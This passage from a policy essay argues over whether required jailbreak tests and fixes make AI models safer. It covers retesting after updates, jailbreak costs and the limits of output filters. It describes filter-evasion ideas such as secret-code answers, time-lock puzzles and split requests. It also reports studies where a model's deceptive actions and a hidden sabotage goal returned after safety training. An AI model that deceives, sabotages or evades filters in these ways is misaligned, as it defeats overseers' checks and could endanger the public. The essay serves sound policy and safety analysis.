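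A fix needs to be tested more than once. The developer can run the regression tests and the harmless questions before releasing the fix, and the outside tester can send the hidden questions on the day of the deadline. An adaptive attack should come after the release, because it takes weeks and the public shouldn't have to wait that long for an urgent filter. A later round of testing also catches fixes that were slow to reach everyone or never worked. Reuters ran such a round on Grok two weeks after its first test.

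### Repairs that later updates undo

A developer that passes every test in March may release a different model under the same name in April. Zhou points out that a product's behaviour can also change when its developer edits the model's standing instructions or the documents it uses, without changing the program that contains the model.

Further training is a particular danger. If the new task is programming, nothing in the error rewards the model for continuing to refuse requests for bombs, so changes to the weights can weaken the refusals by accident. Developers can counter this by mixing the old safety examples into the new training:

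L = L_new + λ × L_safety

L_new is the error on the new task, L_safety is the error on the safety examples, and λ is the weight the developer gives to keeping the repair. A regression test shows whether λ was large enough.

In the study by OpenAI and Apollo, researchers trained a model to avoid covert actions, then trained it further for performance alone. The Decoder reports that deceptive actions increased again and that the model referred to its safety rules less often. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a future model, then used safety training to suppress it. The sabotage returned under adversarial prompts. These experiments concern deception rather than dangerous chemistry, but refusal training changes weights in much the same way, so a fix for outputs about explosives could plausibly fade too.

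*Deep Ignorance* showed in retraining experiments that unlearning can be just as fragile. Data filtering held up much better in those experiments, but AISI found in October 2026 that filtering in open-weight protein models was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

Ordinary product updates can also weaken a model's safeguards. While preparing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI noticed that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted what they refuse, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. OpenAI caught the problem because it compared the new models with earlier ones. It might have missed the decline if it had tested them only against a fixed standard.

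The Chinese standard tells developers to assess a model again after "important" updates, and an assessor checks that the records exist. It doesn't define "important", so a company can decide that an awkward update was a minor one. An order could avoid that argument by listing the changes that require a retest, for example like this:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New threshold for an existing classifier | The original prompts and the harmless questions |
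| New or retrained classifier | All four checks, with fresh hidden questions |
| Further training of the model's weights | All four checks, with the outside filters on and then off |
| New tools or sources of documents | Hidden instructions planted in whatever the model will read |
| New underlying model | Everything, including an adaptive attack |

Testing the model with its filters off matters after further training. A good filter can hide that the model has stopped refusing, leaving the developer with one safeguard when it believes it has two.

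Customers can also change a model after the developer has fixed it. If a mining company fine-tunes a closed model on its manuals, the fix hasn't been tested on the new version. The developer can run the regression tests on that version automatically before letting the company use it. If the weights are open, the company can train a private copy, and no one else may ever know if the fix has stopped working.

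## Do required tests and fixes reduce the danger?

A fix can pass every retest and still do little for public safety if attackers use another method or another model. The case for requiring tests and fixes rests on five premises:

1. Testers find the weaknesses that attackers would find.
2. Fixes raise the cost of an attack, even when they are imperfect.
3. Fixes reach the copies of the model that people use.
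4. Regulators use their power well.
5. The legal duty doesn't discourage companies from looking for faults.

If regulators misuse their power, the scheme can suppress lawful speech. It would mostly waste money and give the public false confidence if any other premise were false.

### Do testers find what attackers would find?

Some attacks may be impossible for any filter to recognise. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge a text by its meaning. Its argument starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a forbidden way. Chatbots write programs and follow programmed instructions, so no filter can judge all their conversations correctly. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but antivirus makers face much the same difficulty in practice.

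Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, for texts of limited length, if a user can have a model write its answers in a secret code, a filter that reads only the answers has to block all of them or none. This is because any innocent-looking answer might be a forbidden one in code. The proof assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes. It doesn't cover filters that also read the request, as Anthropic's 2026 classifier does, or filters that use the model's internal signals.

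Their other argument is that harmless answers can add up to a harmful whole. A user could ask for each function of a piece of ransomware in a separate conversation. In the extreme case, a model that can give only two answers can still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. But at eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 questions, which a developer ought to notice. The attacker also has to know how the parts fit together, unless the model explains that too, so for bomb-making this method works best for people who least need the model's help.

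Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, get a related result from cryptography. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a set amount of computing to open. In the standard design, anyone without the key has to square a number t times:

x → x² → x⁴ → … → x^(2^t) (mod N)

Here N is the product of two large primes that only the sender knows. Extra machines don't speed up the unlocking, because each step needs the result of the one before. If someone locks a harmful request this way, a model that can run t steps can unlock it, but a filter that has to run much faster than the model can't distinguish it from a harmless request.

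The proof requires a model specially built to solve such puzzles and follow the instructions it finds, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. It also assumes, without proof, that the puzzle has no shortcut, and that the filter can't read the model's internal activity. Developers have started to build filters that can. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has classifiers that read this activity and pause an answer while another check runs.

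Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit on filters that check a model's answers, but it matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. A chemist could recognise a procedure for making a bomb much more easily.

The theorems rule out a general guarantee for outside filters, but they don't show how long attackers need to find a gap or whether testers will find it first. Only experiments can answer those questions, and their results are mixed. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time searching for jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 safeguards, and four private red teams attacked them for over a month. OpenAI fixed everything the private teams found before the launch. Yet OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI fixed those too, but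 AISI expects to find more, so a clean report from one team is not enough to show that the safeguards are secure.

Fairly crude testing works on weaker products. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI, a non-profit. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques on each model, then 500 combinations chosen by experts. In the two models that failed, the experts' combinations produced far more universal jailbreaks, but mostly by attacking the same weak points as the random ones. Across ten pairs of model and topic, success rates under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. A regulator could therefore find out where a product is weak without hiring the best attackers. However, the tests left out adaptive attacks, so the results are little evidence of how secure the two models that passed are.

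### Do imperfect fixes raise the cost of an attack?

The most direct measure is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares this time for two unnamed models released six months apart. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* gives the time AISI needed for a later model.

| Model | Topic | Time experts needed |
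|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often a few hours, with inside information |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is large, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. The later figures concern a different topic, so they don't show that progress has stopped. With GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI could also see the exact policy and the filter's reasoning, which a real attacker can't.

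The newest models may be harder to break, though the evidence here comes from the companies' own assessments. Anthropic said in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than its predecessor. Stronger protection also needn't mean more refusals. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust.

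Attacks can also get easier. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once an attacker has such a program, hours of expert work are no longer a good measure of how difficult an attack is.

OpenAI argues that even imperfect safeguards can stop a long attack. A serious hacking operation takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak and each jailbreak worked 90% of the time, an attacker would get through 100 exchanges only about 0.003% of the time (0.9¹⁰⁰). A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, and some of AISI's universal jailbreaks let the model carry out long hacking tasks. The effect also offers less protection against requests for help with explosives, because a procedure can fit in one answer.

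Explosives also seem to get less of the developers' attention. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. In tests by Timm and colleagues, which did include explosives, the experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found about as many in the newer version as in the older one, or more. A regulator that wants safer answers about explosives should probably require them specifically.

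A bigger difficulty is that attackers can change models. If several models can do the job, and breaking model i costs cᵢ, an attacker who shops around pays only

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for those models above $14,200. An attacker who can use any of the four would choose the one that costs least to break, so making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would leave the attacker's cost at $58. Fixing Grok would raise it to $278, and fixing Gemini too would raise it above $14,200. These figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit and that the four models are equally useful, so the order of the costs is more informative than their size.

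Voluntary testing mostly improves the products of companies that already care about safeguards, whereas a legal minimum improves the weakest products. This is a good argument for making tests and fixes compulsory. AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and a law can require that effort. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard that developers could meet with methods their competitors have already published and deployed.

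### Do fixes reach the copies in use?

Fixes don't reach open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. The best closed models used to be well ahead of the open ones, which limited the damage, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that their lead in hacking is shrinking. Through most of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind closed ones. The recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

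A safeguard on the best closed model may therefore keep a new hacking ability from becoming widely available for about half a year. AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer". The delay is valuable if people use it, for instance to fix the software the model can attack.

With explosives, the buffer has probably run out. The open-weight models that NBC News jailbroke in 2025 wrote bomb-making instructions almost every time, though no expert reported checking those answers. Even if some time remained, nobody could use it to patch buildings against bombs. Controls on precursor chemicals seem more useful, because they work no matter which chatbot or book the attacker consulted.

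Regulators can still act before a developer publishes weights. They could require the developer to try removing its own model's safeguards and to publish how much work it took. If the safeguards were easy to remove and the model was dangerous without them, the developer could release the model only to selected users, or not at all. The test would have to include retraining, since users can retrain a model to restore much of what developers remove.

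After a developer publishes a model, the companies that host copies are the main point of control. A model with trillions of parameters needs far more hardware than most people own, so most of its users rent access. A law could make hosts check who is running versions with the safeguards removed at large scale. Determined criminals could still find a host in a permissive country or run a smaller model themselves, so such a law would mainly stop people who take the easiest route.

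Such rules have drawbacks because open models are very useful. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. A country without a leading AI developer can adapt one to its own language and laws. Much of the research on safeguards, including the first tests of unlearning on Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, also depends on published weights. And no government can cut people off from their own copies of an open model the way the US order cut customers off from Fable 5.

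The fairest rule would therefore judge an open model, with its safeguards removed, by what it adds to the open models already available. This comparison makes sense for open weights because people will keep using the earlier copies anyway, though it is a poor excuse for a faulty closed chatbot. Most new open models would pass easily, and regulators could concentrate on the few that go well beyond what people can already download.

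### Will regulators use the power well?

Question banks, classifiers and refusal training work on any topic, so a government can use them against political opinions as easily as against bomb-making instructions. China's testing standard already treats both subversion and the promotion of terrorism as risks that a model must avoid. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and other models 145 political questions, and the Chinese models refused more often. Official testing may explain only part of the difference, because Chinese models may also have learned from censored text, and their developers may be more cautious than the rules require. Still, one would expect more refusals under a system that rewards them on these subjects.

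A legislature can reduce this danger by listing the kinds of help a regulator may act against and including only those that could cause serious physical or financial harm. Such a list would cover instructions for making a bomb but not praise for a banned party. The regulator should also have to publish its orders, with dangerous details removed, and defend them in court. None of this would restrain a government that controls its courts, so the objection is much stronger in countries with such governments.

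Informal pressure bypasses these protections, even in a democracy. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* that OpenAI first offered the model only to a small vetted group, at the US government's request. OpenAI later released it widely. A short delay may have been sensible, but with a request there is no order for a company to appeal or for the public to examine.

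Testing also isn't much use without skilled staff. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while CAISI will receive about $10 million this year. The two sums may not cover the same period, but the difference is still large. Yet the US government has taken a leading model off the market despite having a much smaller testing body, while Britain has almost no power to order fixes.

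Without legal powers, AISI also depends on companies for access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. Anthropic had not explained why. According to Help Net Security, AISI did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But because a company can leave AISI out of testing, AISI can't promise the public that it will see the most dangerous model.

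This dependence gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Its blunt findings on GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that it hasn't become lenient, but its trends report doesn't identify the models it compares. Reporters who watched its red team get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot also agreed not to name the product. Withholding the name makes it harder for attackers to find the weakest product, but also harder for customers to find a safe one. FAR.AI named all four models in its leaderboard and gave the full jailbreak transcripts only to the companies affected. Government testers could do the same once a developer has had time to fix the problems.

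Companies also influence the rules more directly. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and a scale for rating jailbreaks. Regulators need this expertise, and a proposal can be good even if it benefits the company that wrote it. But an agency with few engineers of its own will struggle to tell which parts protect the public and which mainly protect the company.

### Does a legal duty discourage looking for faults?

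A company that finds a dangerous fault may have to report it and pay for a repair, while one that doesn't look can truthfully say that it knew of no problem. Suppose a model has a fault that would cost R to repair. If the company looks, it finds the fault and pays R. If it doesn't look, there is a chance d that an outsider finds the fault, and the company then pays R plus a fine F. On cost alone, looking is worthwhile only if

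R < d × (R + F), which is the same as F > R × (1 − d) / d

If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding the fault, the fine has to be more than nine times the cost of the repair to give a company a financial reason to look for it. At a 50% chance, the fine only has to exceed the repair cost. Companies have other reasons to look, such as their reputation, and OpenAI's 700,000 hours of searching were far more than a token effort. The incentive not to look is probably strongest at companies whose customers don't ask about safeguards.

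Protecting outside testers raises d, which makes the developer's own testing more worthwhile. One way to protect them is a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields testers from punishment if they act in good faith and meet certain conditions. The European Code's promise not to retaliate gives partial protection. AI testing could follow the practice in computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and give the owner time to fix it before they publish. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how far this approach can work for AI safeguards. For tests involving explosives, a safe harbour would also need rules on how testers store the instructions they obtain and whom they may show them to.

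Developers also need some protection when they report faults. OpenAI disclosed that, without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at refusing dangerous biology requests. On the most severe prompts, 5.7% of its responses were unsafe, up from 4.2%. In the same tests, the share of harmless requests that it handled without unnecessary refusals rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. Such comparisons are useful to a regulator, but a company that expected a fine for every decline might stop making them. The law could waive fines for faults that a company finds, reports and repairs on time, and keep heavy fines for faults that it hides. The waiver should not apply if a journalist or another outsider found the fault first.

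A company can also organise its business so that the rules don't apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It describes three ways of doing this under the EU's AI Act: staying outside its scope, using an exemption, or moving into a category with lighter duties. The Act was too new to provide much evidence of such behaviour, so the paper relied on examples from other industries. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make similar crops that the rules didn't cover.

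An AI developer might try to avoid the EU AI Act's requirements by having a person approve each answer and arguing that the product no longer acts autonomously, or by describing a model as only for scientific research. It might also keep a model's training just below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. That is very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, so large developers would more likely be trying to avoid delay or disclosure. A small company might do it just to save the money.

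Rules based on what a model does are harder to avoid than rules based on its size or label. A developer can cut a model's training computation by a tenth to stay under a threshold, but that won't stop the model from giving bomb-making instructions to a tester. Regulators could still use computation to decide which models to test first, as long as the duty to fix a model depends on what the tests find.
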